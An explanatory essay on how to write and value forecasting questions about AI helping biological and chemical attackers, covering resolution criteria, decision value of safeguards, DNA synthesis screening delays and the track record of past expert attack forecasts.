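# Forecasting AI Help for Biological and Chemical Attackers: Questions Settled Only by an Attack, and Earlier Indicators

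## AI uplift questions and what can settle them

AI uplift in biological and chemical attacks is how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools such as search engines, textbooks and published papers. AI companies and governments care about uplift because it affects which requests a model should refuse, who may use a less restricted version, and whether to release the model at all. These attacks are rare, so direct evidence is scarce. Some researchers have therefore turned to forecasting, which means collecting probabilities for future events and later checking them against what happened.

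Uplift is the difference between a person's chance of completing a task with AI and their chance without it. Suppose someone with a search engine would succeed one time in a hundred, and with a chatbot as well would succeed three times in a hundred. The uplift is two percentage points. AI also tripled the chance, but a reader who hears only "tripled" will probably picture something bigger. A model that repeats what any library holds gives no uplift, however alarming its output looks. Uplift also depends on the person, since a trained microbiologist and a school-leaver start with different chances and get stuck in different places.

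According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), "uplift" generally means any change in human performance that comes from access to AI, but safety researchers use it to mean a gain in capability that may create or amplify a risk. The guidelines recommend dropping the loose label "human uplift study" and naming four things: the AI system, the outcome, the population, and what the comparison group has in place of the AI. Checking for these four things is also a good test of a forecasting question, and "Will AI give attackers uplift?" specifies none of them.

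Specifying what uplift means is hard even for people with a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes an experiment with volunteers, says that uplift "is not well defined and therefore difficult to operationalize as a measurement". It suggests that uplift for a lone, low-skilled attacker with little money might simply mean getting through the procedure with poor materials and no new equipment. A well-funded group would need a different measure.

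### Forecasting questions and their resolution criteria

People answer a forecasting question by giving a probability that a specified event will happen by a specified date. Metaculus, an online platform with thousands of forecasters, combines their probabilities into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and scores each forecaster once the outcome is known. Scoring requires a resolution criterion, the written rule for what observation settles the question and how. Metaculus compares it to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand the rule differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the combined probability will mix answers to two different questions.

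In its advice to question writers, Metaculus suggests replacing "When will the United States collapse?", a question whose answer nobody could agree on, with one about the country's score in a future edition of the *Freedom in the World* report, which anyone can look up. The score is a proxy for collapse, something people can measure in place of the outcome that matters. The new question has a clear answer but gives up some validity, which is how closely a criterion tracks the real-world risk it is meant to represent.

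Metaculus doesn't score forecasters on questions it resolves as "Ambiguous" or "Annulled." It uses "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question has failed.

### From a test score to an attack

Question writers can choose from many criteria to settle questions about AI help for attackers. The examples below are invented, and the times are approximate.

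| What settles the question | Example | When an answer can come |
|---|---|---|
| A knowledge test | Will a model outscore specialist virologists on a fixed set of exam questions by next June? | Days after a model's release |
| A written plan that experts grade | Will a panel of experts judge a plan that novices wrote with AI to be complete and workable? | Weeks |
| A laboratory trial with a harmless organism | Will novices with AI finish a set task more often than novices with only a search engine? | Months, sometimes more than a year |
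| A foiled plot | Will a court find that AI materially helped someone who was preparing an attack? | Years, on no predictable date |
| A completed attack | Will an attacker who had material help from AI cause mass casualties before 2030? | After the harm, or at the deadline |

Criteria further down the table tend to be more valid because each covers more of what an attacker would have to do. In a toy case, an attacker needs only knowledge and practical skill, with a one in two chance of getting the knowledge right and a one in a hundred chance of managing the practical work, so the overall chance of success is one in two hundred. An AI that completely solved the knowledge problem would produce a large gain on a knowledge exam but raise the overall chance only to one in a hundred. An AI that instead raised the chance of managing the practical work to one in ten would raise the overall chance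 to one in twenty without changing the exam score.

Experts who grade a written plan can at least judge whether its steps fit together. A laboratory trial also shows how people handle the equipment and what mistakes they make, but the volunteers don't want to hurt anyone and have nothing to hide from the police. A foiled plot involves a real plotter, but only a completed attack includes every step.

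This is only a tendency, however. Police find some plots and miss others, and clumsy plotters may be easier to find. A more serious problem is that uplift is a comparison, and the laboratory trial is the only real-world test in the table with a comparison group. An attack proves that somebody could do it, but there is no otherwise identical attacker without a chatbot to compare them with.

The delay is also lopsided. An attack can settle a question as "yes" on any day, but "no" has to wait for the deadline.

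### What would settle some real questions

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will human bioengineering activities cause a biological event of high consequence* (2025) sits near the bottom of the table. It opened in February 2025 and closes on 1 January 2030. A "yes" requires "an engineered biological entity causing widespread disease" in people, animals or plants. To establish the origin, RAND's team wants at least two declarations from sources on its list, or a credible admission from those responsible. The team will accept a finding that engineering was highly likely, without conclusive proof.

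This question leaves out much of what worries people about AI and attackers. Its criteria do not mention AI. Accidents count, so a laboratory leak could resolve it to "yes". It is therefore not strictly an attack-resolved question, which is one that only a real attack or a deliberately caused outbreak can resolve to "yes". Organisms that already exist in their current form outside laboratories do not count. If a novice followed a chatbot's instructions, spread a natural pathogen and killed many people, the question would still resolve to "no". It is a sensible question about engineered disease, but it has low validity as a question about AI uplift, even though it takes an enormous event to settle it.

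A forecasting question can mention AI without measuring how much AI helps attackers. *Will an AI system design a pathogen*, on the prediction market Manifold, depends on whether the World Health Organization declares an emergency over such a pathogen by the end of July 2030. Users trade on the outcome, and the price, which serves as a probability, stood at 21%. One commenter estimated a 20% chance that AI designs a pathogen unaided, or 90% with significant human input, then a 10% chance that it escapes a laboratory and a 50% chance that it spreads far enough. Multiplying these gives 1% or 4.5%, far below the market price. The commenter's steps describe a laboratory escape, with no attacker involved.

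At the other extreme, a company's own report can settle a question. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024) concerned whether OpenAI would report a system with a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" by the end of 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and "pre-mitigation" means before the company adds safeguards. OpenAI's definition of High at the time, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* quotes, included a model that would enable "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create such a threat, which is recognisably uplift. But OpenAI's report settles the question, and that report depends on the company's tests, its caution and how it classifies risk, as well as on the model.

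In April 2025, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the CBRN score with a "Biological and Chemical" category. A survey with 421 respondents had included a question about that score, and in May *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) announced that the question would have to be resolved as ambiguous.

In July OpenAI launched an agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. The system card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, called the decision precautionary and said the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

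The survey question eventually resolved "yes". The median respondent had given it 30%, and Epoch AI thought a later model, GPT-5.2, had probably met the old definition. Within about a year, the same wording went from heading for "Ambiguous" to resolving "yes", and in between there was a precautionary label that a strict reader might or might not have accepted.

Rewriting the question for the new rules does not solve that last problem. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) opened on 1 July 2025 and covers the dates on which OpenAI reports the High and Critical levels. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a company that treats a model as High is reporting that the model has achieved High.

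Manifold also hosts a question near the knowledge end, *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production*. A "yes" requires that, by the end of 2026, AI can supply a plan complete down to the important details, not just an outline. An experiment inside a company with an unreleased model can show this, so the question can resolve "yes" without any action by an attacker.

Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* is the closest of these to the subject, and the messiest. It names a population, people with a high-school education, and a deadline at the end of 2029. Any one of five things turns it to "yes":

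- an explicit statement by one of several named bodies that AI has "materially lowered barriers" for non-experts
- a government-backed study or official red-team exercise (a test in which people play the attacker) that shows AI improving such people's capabilities
- strong published research that shows uplift
- an officially documented incident or foiled attempt in which investigators or courts conclude that AI "materially enabled" someone with no scientific or technical education beyond school
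- new regulations or export controls that explicitly cite the risk from non-experts

A handful of traders set the price at 70%. That number is hard to act on because a sentence in a regulation and a terrorist on trial would both count, and they would call for very different responses. Someone deciding about safeguards would learn more from five separate questions.

### What a question can supply

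People who argue about whether a forecasting question is good often have different uses in mind. One use is to get a probability that can guide decisions now. If forecasters with good records put the chance of an AI-assisted attack before 2030 at 8%, and a company had assumed 1%, the company can tighten its safeguards without waiting for the question to resolve.

An answer can also trigger action, as OpenAI's High label does. When the company applied it to the agent, the matching safeguards came with it. An attack would also trigger a lot of action, which might prevent a second attack but would not help the people hurt in the first. How much the delay matters depends on decision value, the expected gain from being able to choose differently once an answer is known.

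The last use is to build a record of which forecasters to trust, which requires scoring their forecasts against outcomes. Under the commonly used Brier rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the probability and the result, with "yes" counting as 1. A respondent who gave a 30% probability to OpenAI's High score receives a penalty of 0.49, and one who gave it 60% receives 0.16. If the survey's organisers had kept the answer as "Ambiguous", neither respondent would have received a score that could be used to compare them.

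A question that resolves late can't trigger timely action or give its forecasters a timely track record. People may still be able to use the forecast probability long before the question closes, but only if they trust it. If the attack question won't produce scores for years, that trust has to rest on something else, most obviously the forecasters' accuracy on questions that closed sooner. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a partial substitute that gives feedback in days, in which highly accurate forecasters are split into teams and each team is scored on how well it predicts the other's median. The paper calls this a silver standard, which seems right, since two teams can agree and both be wrong.

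Karger and colleagues also propose looking for early-warning indicators, which leads to a kind of question that might make the trigger usable too. A leading-indicator question is about an earlier event that should shift the estimated risk of attack, and that people can settle before an attack happens. Karger and colleagues want clusters of such indicators, each strongly correlated with the feared outcome but only weakly with the others, so that each adds new information. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such questions about AI risk in general. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and drew from the interviews 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views.

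An early event is useful as an indicator only to the extent that it should shift the estimate. Karger and colleagues describe a general trade-off between rigor and relevance, in which questions that resolve quickly and cleanly are of debatable relevance, and plainly relevant ones may take decades to resolve. The trade-off is harsher for AI-assisted attacks, because the answer to the most relevant question comes from an attack that causes casualties. A person deciding about safeguards can wait for that answer or act sooner on a test that may have little to do with whether anyone will ever carry out an attack.

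## How the timing of an answer affects its worth

Suppose a company is deciding whether to restrict a new model, and someone offers it a study of how much the model helps novices. If the company would restrict the model whatever the study found, the study is worth nothing to this decision, however good the science. If some results would lead the company to release the model instead, the study has value, and how much depends on how harmful the wrong choice would be and how likely the company was to make it without the study. This is the study's decision value, a concept that Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, formalized in *Information Value Theory* (1966).

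An answer's decision value is the expected result of choosing after hearing it, minus the expected result of the best choice available now. The first figure is the average result of the best choice after each possible answer, weighted by how likely that answer is. If someone gets an answer for free and can ignore it, its decision value can't be negative, but it is often zero.

### When a safeguard is worth its cost

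Meteorologists use a simple version of this calculation, the cost-loss model. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes someone deciding whether to protect against bad weather, such as ice on a road. Protection costs C whether or not ice forms. Without protection, ice causes a loss of L, so if the probability of ice is p, the average loss is pL. Protection is therefore worth paying for when p is greater than C/L. For winter road-gritting, Richardson cites a ratio of 0.125, which means sending out the lorries when the chance of ice is above one in eight.

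Grit may deal with the ice completely, but a safeguard against biological attack will probably remove only part of the risk. Call that part r. Without the safeguard, the expected loss each year is pL. With it, the decision-maker pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. Adopting the safeguard is cheaper when

C + (1 − r)pL < pL, or, after rearranging, p > C/(rL).

Forecasters of attacks supply only p. The other three quantities must also be estimated, and mistakes in those estimates matter just as much. For example, if a safeguard works half as well as its designers hoped, the threshold doubles. The rule also assumes that the decision-maker cares only about average cost over the long run, which Richardson lists among the model's limitations. A government that would pay extra to avoid the worst outcomes should act at a lower probability.

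### A worked example

In this illustrative example, an attack would cost $20 trillion, and a safeguard that costs $100 billion a year would remove 70% of the expected loss. The safeguard breaks even if the probability of an attack is 0.71% a year, which is $100 billion divided by $14 trillion (70% of $20 trillion).

The $20 trillion figure is consistent with estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), which equates 12,000 expected deaths with about $100 billion. At that rate per death, the central estimate it uses for an engineered epidemic that takes hold, 2.5 million deaths, comes to about $21 trillion.

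The decision-maker doesn't know the annual risk of attack. There is a one in five chance that it is 1.5% and a four in five chance that it is 0.3%. Both percentages come from a forecasting survey of specialists. The average risk is 0.54%, which is below the threshold. The safeguard would prevent an average of $75.6 billion of losses a year at a cost of $100 billion, so without further information the best choice is to go without it.

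That choice might be badly wrong. In the high-risk world, the safeguard prevents $210 billion of losses a year, a net gain of $110 billion. In the low-risk world, it prevents only $42 billion, a net loss of $58 billion. With a perfect early answer, the decision-maker would know which world is real before any attack, and would adopt the safeguard only in the high-risk world. The chance of gaining $110 billion is one in five, so the answer is worth $22 billion a year. No test of the risk level can be worth more than that to this decision-maker.

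Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose an uplift trial, which compares people given AI with people given only other tools, would come out positive in 80% of high-risk worlds and 10% of low-risk ones, for an overall 24% chance of a positive result. A positive result would raise the probability of being in a high-risk world from 20% to 67% and the estimated annual risk to 1.1%. Adopting the safeguard would then bring an expected net gain of $54 billion a year. Multiplying that gain by the 24% chance of a positive result gives a decision value of about $13 billion a year. The decision-maker should still act on a positive result, even though a third of them would be false alarms.

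Now suppose the trial comes out positive in 60% of high-risk worlds and 40% of low-risk ones. A positive result would raise the chance of the high-risk world from 20% to 27%, but the annual risk would rise only to 0.63%, still below the threshold. A negative result would lower the risk. The trial is therefore worth nothing, because the decision-maker would go without the safeguard after either result.

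A result changes the choice in this example only if it is at least 2.1 times as likely in the high-risk world as in the low-risk one. This ratio is 8 for a positive result from the good trial and 1.5 for one from the poor trial. If two poor trials have independent errors, two positives have a ratio of 2.25, which is enough to change the choice. The pair is therefore worth about $0.5 billion a year, even though either trial alone is worth nothing.

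The value of a test also depends on what the safeguard costs. This table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Annual cost of the safeguard | Best choice with no answer | Value of a perfect answer | Value of the 80%/10% trial | Value of the 60%/40% trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Adopt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $50 billion | Adopt | $6.4 billion | 0 | 0 |
| $75 billion | Adopt, narrowly | $26 billion | $18 billion | $5 billion |
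| $100 billion | Go without | $22 billion | $13 billion | 0 |
| $150 billion | Go without | $12 billion | $1 billion | 0 |
| $250 billion | Go without | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The safeguard is worth its cost in both worlds at $30 billion and in neither at $250 billion, so at those prices learning which world is real wouldn't change the decision. Tests are worth most when the choice is close. The poor trial is worth nothing if the safeguard costs $100 billion, but $5 billion a year if it costs $75 billion.

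Weather forecasts show the same pattern. Richardson examined five-day forecasts of more than a millimetre of rain. Users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while users with ratios below 0.2 or above 0.6 got none. People who argue about whether an AI test is "informative" about attacks tend to overlook how much its value depends on the user. A particular company can gain nothing from an informative test, and a test with modest accuracy can still be well worth running.

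The $13 billion for the good trial is probably a little too high, because it counts only the year's wasted spending from a false alarm. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds a penalty for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms, and finds that the value of forecasts depends heavily on such assumptions. A safety team that persuades its company to restrict a harmless model may find it harder to persuade the company the next year.

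### What waiting for an attack buys

An attack also provides fairly strong evidence, because in any given year it is five times as likely in the high-risk world as in the low-risk one. If an attack happens, the probability of the high-risk world rises from 0.2 to 0.56, and the annual risk rises from 0.54% to 0.97%. That risk is above the threshold, so the decision-maker should then adopt the safeguard, with an expected net gain of about $35 billion for each later year.

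But an attack has only a 0.54% chance of happening in the first year. Multiplying the two shows that a year of waiting for an attack is worth about $0.19 billion for each later year protected. The good trial, once finished, is worth $13 billion for each later year, almost 70 times as much. Even after 20 years without the safeguard, there is only about a one in ten chance that an attack will have settled the question, and if the world is the high-risk one, each of those years has had an avoidable expected cost of $110 billion.

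The $20 trillion loss counts against an attack-resolved question only if someone waits for the answer before acting, and so goes unprotected until it arrives. Writing the question doesn't itself cause the loss, so leaving it unwritten wouldn't prevent it.

The value of waiting for an answer depends somewhat on how large an attack must be to count. Suppose a question resolves on any deliberate release that injures people, and such releases are ten times as common as catastrophic ones in both worlds. A year of waiting would then be worth $1.9 billion for each later year protected, and the first attack would usually do far less damage. Such a question would give a better warning, though still a much poorer one than the good trial.

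### Lead time and deployment time

Real safeguards take time to build, and some need a law, although we have so far assumed that the safeguard works as soon as the answer arrives. An answer can help prevent a particular attack only if its lead time, the time between the answer and the harm, is longer than the time the safeguard takes to deploy. If a trial reveals the danger two years before an attack and the safeguard takes three years to deploy, the safeguard will be ready a year too late to help.

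Nobody knows the date of an attack in advance, so delay steadily reduces an answer's worth. In the example, each year between the answer and a working safeguard reduces the value of a perfect answer by $22 billion, or the value of the good trial by $13 billion.

Screening of synthetic DNA gives an idea of how long the delay can be. Companies that make DNA to order check the sequence and the customer to avoid supplying someone who is assembling a dangerous pathogen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that researchers still regard synthesis as the key point for intercepting misuse, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material. Screening is therefore one of the more obvious defenses to strengthen if AI turns out to help attackers.

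*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the American screening effort back to 2002, when scientists reported making poliovirus from synthetic material. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory screening standards and proposed tying federal research money to the use of compliant suppliers. The officials who took up its report preferred voluntary guidance, which was easy to update and needed no new regulator. The government published that guidance in 2010.

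The White House first tied federal funding to DNA screening in April 2024, through a framework with two stages. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* gives the planned dates as 26 April 2025 and 13 October 2026. On 5 May 2025, nine days after the first date, President Trump signed an order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. They issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027.

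The deployment time therefore depends on when the clock starts.

| Start of the clock | Time until October 2027 |
|---|---|
| The advisory board's recommendation, December 2006 | Almost 21 years |
| The presidential order, May 2025 | 29 months |
| The published policy, November 2026 | 11 months |

If officials have already written a policy and are waiting only for a reason to issue it, 11 months is a fair estimate of the delay. If they have the president's backing but still have to write the policy, 29 months is a better estimate, and in the example that delay would reduce the value of a perfect answer by about $53 billion. The 21 years isn't an ordinary deployment time, because the government had chosen a voluntary system for much of that period, but it is a reason not to assume that a worrying result will persuade people quickly. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening in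 the four years since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, but many of the recent ones are bills, letters and strategy documents that don't put any screening in place.

The October 2027 date could also slip. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to write the standards and test the screening systems, and NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University says NIST has a great deal to do in a very short time.

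Even if the policy isn't delayed, it binds only people and organisations that take federal life-sciences money. *A risk-based framework* estimates that about a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States has no federal funding. A proposed European Union law would cover all sellers and manufacturers there, and Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal that by 2030 more than 80% of companies that provide synthetic DNA or the machines for making it should screen both orders and customers. In the rule, r therefore starts low and rises as coverage spreads. A safeguard that would be well worth having in 2030 may not look worthwhile in its first year, so a decision-maker who judges it on that year alone may never adopt it.

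Companies can act much faster with their own models. OpenAI's agent launched with its safeguards in place, but only because the company had prepared them beforehand. A company can also restrict a model on its own servers in days, though it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Paying to prepare a safeguard can be worthwhile before the safeguard is worth adopting. Suppose advance work would cut the deployment time from three years to one. With the good trial under way, each of the two extra years of protection is worth $13 billion, so the decision-maker should be willing to spend up to $26 billion on preparation, but should adopt the safeguard only if the trial comes out positive.

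Delay also changes which test is best. If the good trial gives its result today and a perfect answer takes three years, then, ignoring deployment, the trial is worth $13 billion a year from now on and the perfect answer $22 billion a year from the fourth year. The perfect answer is worth more in total only if the results stay relevant for more than about seven years. Few results about a particular AI system will stay relevant that long, so there is a strong case for running the quick, imperfect test first, even if someone runs the slow one as well.

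### Whether an attack-resolved question is useless

Attack-resolved questions are still worth asking, even though the answer is worth only $0.19 billion and comes with a catastrophe, because the forecast supplies the p in the rule from the day the question opens. A trial result can't be used in the rule until somebody converts it into a probability of attack, which is hard and contentious.

Edieal Pinker argued in a 2005 paper on terror warnings that weighing the costs and benefits of a defence is "a meaningless exercise without an assessment of the likelihood or frequency of attack". *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) quotes the paper at length. Pinker's example was a survey of security experts, 62% of whom put the chance of a nuclear attack in the next decade between 10% and 50%. The top of that range would justify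 five times as much defensive spending as the bottom, so the experts' estimates gave decision-makers some guidance but still left them a very wide choice of budgets.

Righetti's estimates show that a probability can be useful to a decision-maker before any attack has tested it. If AI passed two thresholds, one for help with laboratory work and one for help with planning, Righetti estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion in harm, which is enough to meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave lower median estimates, with the probability rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and 6,000 extra deaths a year, or about $50 billion at the same rate.

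A safeguard that removed 70% of the extra loss would be worth up to $70 billion a year on Righetti's figures and up to $35 billion on the reviewers'. If it cost $10 billion, a company should go ahead whichever figures are right, but at $50 billion the decision would depend on which are right. The medians are also very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher probability runs from 0.15% to 13%, and at the bottom of that range there might be little or no extra risk to remove.

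A forecast can change a decision only if the decision-maker has some reason to trust the forecasters, but she doesn't have to trust them completely. In the example, her own estimate of the risk is 0.54% and the threshold for adopting the safeguard is 0.71%. A group of forecasters puts the risk at 1.5%, and she takes a weighted average of the two estimates. If she gives the forecasters a weight of a fifth, she gets 0.73% and should adopt the safeguard. If she gives them a weight of a tenth, she gets 0.64% and does nothing, as she would have without their forecast. A modest track record could be enough to raise the weight from a tenth to a fifth.

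The answer also has value after an attack has occurred. The $0.19 billion is small because attacks are rare, but in the example, someone who has just lived through an attack and can still prevent the next one stands to gain $35 billion a year. Attacks prompt safeguards. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the DNA company Blue Heron Biotech agreed to test software that compared its customers' orders with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, according to Epstein and colleagues.

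But a second attack may follow soon after the first. If the first attacker used a widely available AI system, others could already be using it too, and even the 11 months between finishing a screening policy and its taking full effect might be too long. One company responded quickly to the letters with a software test, but that was a small step, and the government's voluntary guidance did not come for another nine years.

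People sometimes respond just as fast when nobody has been hurt. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a short fragment of smallpox DNA, designed to pose as little hazard as possible, for delivery to a house in London. Epstein and colleagues think DNA companies probably took the story as a warning. That summer Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to harmonise their security practices, partly to have sound rules in place before anything bad happened. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

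## What forecasters learn while no attack occurs

In the worked example, the decision-maker should adopt the $100 billion safeguard if the annual risk of attack is 1.5%, but not if it is 0.3%. Suppose one forecaster gives the first figure and another gives the second. If no attack occurs, waiting to find out which of them to trust would take longer than anyone's career.

The forecaster who says 1.5% gives a quiet year a probability of 98.5%. The one who says 0.3% gives it 99.7%. A quiet year therefore favours the lower forecast, but only by a ratio of 0.997 to 0.985, or about 1.012. Ratios from successive years multiply, so the number of quiet years that add up to ten-to-one evidence is

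ln(10) / ln(0.997/0.985) = 2.303 / 0.0121 ≈ 190.

Ten to one is a modest standard, since a single positive result from the good trial in the example supplies eight-to-one evidence. The decision-maker initially put the chance of being in the high-risk world at 20%, and after 20 years without an attack she should still put it at 16.4%. Her estimate of the annual risk would fall from 0.54% to 0.50%. A single attack would be as strong evidence for the high-risk world as about 133 quiet years are against it.

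Even 190 years is an optimistic estimate, because if the true risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of getting through that period without an attack is only a little better than even. The calculation also assumes that the risk never changes, but biological knowledge changes greatly over such a long period. In 1836, 190 years ago, Robert Koch's proof that a bacterium causes anthrax was still four decades away. A forecast about attackers who use this year's AI models will be out of date long before enough years have passed without an attack to test it.

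### Scores and commoner events

Keeping score doesn't get round the problem. Under the Brier rule, which squares the gap between forecast and result, a forecaster who says q about an event with a true probability of p has an expected penalty of

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The p(1 − p) term comes from chance, which no forecaster can avoid, and (q − p)² is the penalty for a forecast q that differs from the true probability p. If the true probability is 1.5% a year, a forecast of 0.3% adds an average penalty of (0.015 − 0.003)², or 0.000144, each year.

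Results in a typical year are worse than that tiny average suggests. In a year without an attack, the forecaster who correctly said 1.5% receives a penalty of 0.000225, and the one who wrongly said 0.3% receives 0.000009. The worse forecaster receives the smaller penalty every year until there is an attack, when the penalties are 0.970 and 0.994. A leaderboard started today would more likely than not rank the worse forecaster first for the next 45 years.

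For comparison, *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) tested AI forecasters on 1,499 questions that closed within about three months. Gemini 3 Pro's average Brier penalty was 0.134 and GPT-5's was 0.149, a gap about a hundred times as large as 0.000144. Because each question has only one yes-or-no outcome, as the paper points out, it takes many questions to tell even a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one, and forecasters have far fewer than 1,499 questions about attacks.

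Some scoring rules penalise a forecaster far more heavily than others for giving a low probability to something that happens. Those rules make the scores larger, but a year without an attack provides the same evidence. Only forecasting a more common event shortens the wait. The rates in this table are invented, and the higher rate is always five times the lower.

| Lower and higher forecasts | Quiet time needed for ten-to-one evidence |
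|---|---|
| 0.3% or 1.5% a year | 190 years |
| 3% or 15% a year | 17 years |
| An average of 0.3 or 1.5 incidents a year | Just under 2 years |

Small chemical incidents, which might injure a few people and never make the international news, probably belong near the bottom of the table. Forecasters could build a track record on them within a few years, especially since they could also learn from the number of incidents. But that record would mostly measure how well they predict the frequency of crude attempts. It would be much weaker evidence of whether AI could help someone start an epidemic, which is a far harder task. Forecasters have no such record for events nobody has seen, which is why JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government, concluded that models of those events can't be validated.

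### Two decades of forecasts

Some forecasts of biological and chemical attacks are now old enough to check. In late 2004 and early 2005, Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, polled specialists on weapons and security. Pinker used this survey as an example of how widely experts differ. Lugar and his staff chose 132 people, and 85 replied.

| Attack | Within five years: average (median) | Within ten years: average (median) |
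|---|---|---|
| Major biological terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with numerous fatalities | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) |
| Dirty bomb (a device that scatters radioactive material) affecting a major part of a city | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) |
| Attack with a nuclear explosion | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) |

Some of these answers are odd. The median for a chemical attack is 15% over both five and ten years, as if the second five years carried no risk. On the ten-year nuclear question, about 16% of the answers fell between 50% and 59%, and only about 1% in each of the neighbouring bands. Baxter and colleagues, who analysed the survey at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, infer that many people answered exactly 50%. Some of those people may have meant that they had no idea, which would have raised the averages.

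In 2024 Baxter and colleagues reported that none of the attacks in the survey had happened, and they judged the experts to be poor predictors. That verdict is probably directionally right, but their calculations don't support it very well. One calculation treats each average of the experts' forecasts as a rate of attack and works out the chance of no attack in three five-year periods. For biological attacks the chance is 53%, and the analysts remark that the experts' averages did no better than a coin flip. But an outcome that had a 53% chance on the experts' own figures is hardly evidence against them. The analysts also compare these chances with the share of experts who answered exactly 0%, about 4% on the five-year biological question. This treats only those experts as correct, but giving 5% to an event that doesn't happen isn't a mistake.

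A fairer test compares the experts with a forecaster who put the risk of a major biological attack at 0.3% a year. The experts' average of 32.6% over ten years implies a 45% chance of 20 years without one, if the rate stays the same. The lower forecast implies a 94% chance. Two decades without a major attack are therefore about two-to-one evidence for the lower forecast.

The experts' forecasts look worse when all four kinds of attack are considered together. If the risks were independent, the average forecasts would imply only a 4% chance of 20 years without any of the attacks, and the medians 11%. The risks probably aren't independent, since one capable group or one badly guarded country could raise several of them at once. Still, the averages were probably too high. But the record can't distinguish a 10% chance of a biological attack per decade from a 1% chance, because 20 years without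 one are only 1.2 times as likely at the lower figure.

A calculation by Baxter and colleagues shows how little a forecast should change when no attack occurs. They started with the spread of the experts' answers and updated it on the absence of nuclear attacks, which lowered the average probability of an attack within ten years from 29.2% to 23.2%. They offer this only as an illustration, because they don't think the survey is good enough to serve as a starting point.

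Their other complaints about the survey are stronger. The respondents were "elites" known to Lugar and his staff, so the results describe those people and not the whole profession. The published report gives charts and averages but no individual answers. Researchers who wrote a 2005 paper on nuclear terrorism asked for the anonymous responses, but Lugar's office declined on privacy grounds, according to the Baxter and colleagues appendix. As a result, nobody outside the senator's office can score the individual answers of 85 people, who each answered up to eight probability questions whose deadlines have passed.

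Lugar had warned that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll of the entire national security community." Baxter and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it up to mid-2023, and only 14 criticised it. Another 15 raised doubts but still used its numbers. A presentation from the California Department of Public Health and another on the risks facing New York State used the survey to argue for disaster funding. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that anyone who agreed with the experts should give high priority to securing radioactive material everywhere. But Baxter and colleagues found few federal documents that cited the survey, and little direct evidence that it changed policy or anyone's mind.

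Some of the numbers changed as people repeated them. Lugar's report put the combined risk of all four kinds of attack at up to 50% over five years and 70% over ten. The Norwegian environmental group Bellona ran a headline that gave the 70% as the chance of a nuclear terrorist act. Baxter and colleagues couldn't work out where the combined figures came from. Combining the medians for the four kinds of attack as independent risks gives 48% and 67%, so Lugar's staff may have done that and rounded up.

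A bolder forecast came three years later from the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, which Congress had created and former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent led. *World at Risk* (2008), the commission's report, predicted that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. The Director of National Intelligence publicly agreed, according to the commission's progress report, *The Clock Is Ticking* (2009).

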